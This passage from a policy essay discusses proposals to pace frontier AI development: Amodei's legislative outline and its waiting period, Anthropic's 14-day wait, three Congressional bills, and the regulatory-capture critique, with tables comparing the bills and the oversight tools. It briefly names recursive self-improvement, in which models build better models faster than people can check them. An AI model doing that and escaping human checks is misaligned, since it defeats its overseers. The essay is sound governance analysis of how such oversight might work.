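All these tools work better if AI changes slowly enough for people to use them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow development, which a government could have without ever using it.

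Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for developers to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he followed this with an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
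- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both release and training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees, much as supervisors do in banks.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- A model that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security could not go ahead.

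The waiting period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days. It is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models faster than people can check them. It differs from the speed limits that economists have modelled, which cap a technology's scale.

A wait delays progress by less than its full length, because the developer can keep using its previous model. If the new model would double the speed of research, a company that waits 90 days does the work it could have done in 45 days with the new model, so it falls 45 days behind. Over six generations of models, waits of 60 to 90 days would put a company six to nine months behind. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so the waits could use up most of that lead. This helps explain why he also wants stricter controls on chip exports and an agreement with China. *We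 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of models after self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

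The length of the waiting period matters less than what people do with it. Evaluators could run many automated tests in 60 to 90 days, but they could not repeat the 2025 biology trial, in which the participants' part alone took eight weeks. A developer might also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. The waiting period also depends on evaluators inside the companies, because somebody would have to watch how the companies use their models internally.

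### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
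|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
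| Pace of development | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulator can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Its limits on growth could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

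The bill's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If developers release a new model every six months, three generations would appear before then. The delay would give the new regulator time to hire people, which is a good reason to start hiring before the law passes.

The MONITOR Act would largely write the Trump administration's current practice into law. That would change more than it seems to, because the next president could otherwise drop the practice as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. The next president could just as easily drop the White House's instruction that frontier developers hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

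### Is pacing a way to protect large companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argued that large companies with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for their own use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

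Fixed compliance costs can favour large companies. A cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, and all the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million. But Amodei's rules would exempt companies far from the frontier, so the start-up would pay nothing. Businesses that modify a frontier model are harder to classify. European regulators already struggle to say when a modified model becomes a new one, and a vague answer could bring many small companies under the rules.

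VandeHei and Allen mention another reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. This is a reason to worry about small models, but it doesn't answer Sacks, because extending the rules to them would strengthen his point about costs.

The waiting period is a poor way to protect a leading company, because it applies to whoever has just built a significantly better model and so gives rivals time to catch up. Regulatory capture is more likely through details such as test design. The largest companies could supply the experts who design the tests, and the tests could then suit those companies' own models. Sacks's charge is a good reason to have the government design the tests, which the SAFE AI Act comes closest to doing.

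### How the tools compare

The ratings below are judgements. They assume that each tool has a basis in law and enough money to work.

| Tool | Knowledge it produces | How it withstands entrenched interests | Cost if the fears prove wrong | How easily a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff and testing | A lot, before and after release | Poorly, because a budget cut is enough | Public money and experts' time | Easily, but rebuilding takes years |
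| Whistleblower protection | Occasional, but hard to get otherwise | Well, since few people oppose it openly | Very low | Only by changing the law |
| Transparency and incident reports | Moderate, and companies choose much of it | Fairly well, because they cost companies little | Low | Only by changing the law |
| Triggers | Regular measurements | Well until a large company crosses one | Almost none unless there is a false alarm | Easily, if a regulator sets the thresholds |
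| Expiry dates | Little, apart from the debate over renewal | Badly for restrictions, well for limits on state laws | Low, because the rule ends | By doing nothing |
| Scheduled reviews | Moderate | Poorly, since governments can ignore them | Very low | Easily |
| Adjustable expert powers | A lot, if the experts can demand data | Depends on who can dismiss the experts | Moderate, since experts may restrict too much | Easily within the limits set by law |
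| Waiting period | Moderate, if evaluators use the time | Untested | Weeks or months of progress per model | Easily, but not the lost time |
| Approval before release | A lot about each model | Well at first, though large companies may shape the tests | High, if it delays many useful models | Hard once companies have adapted to it |
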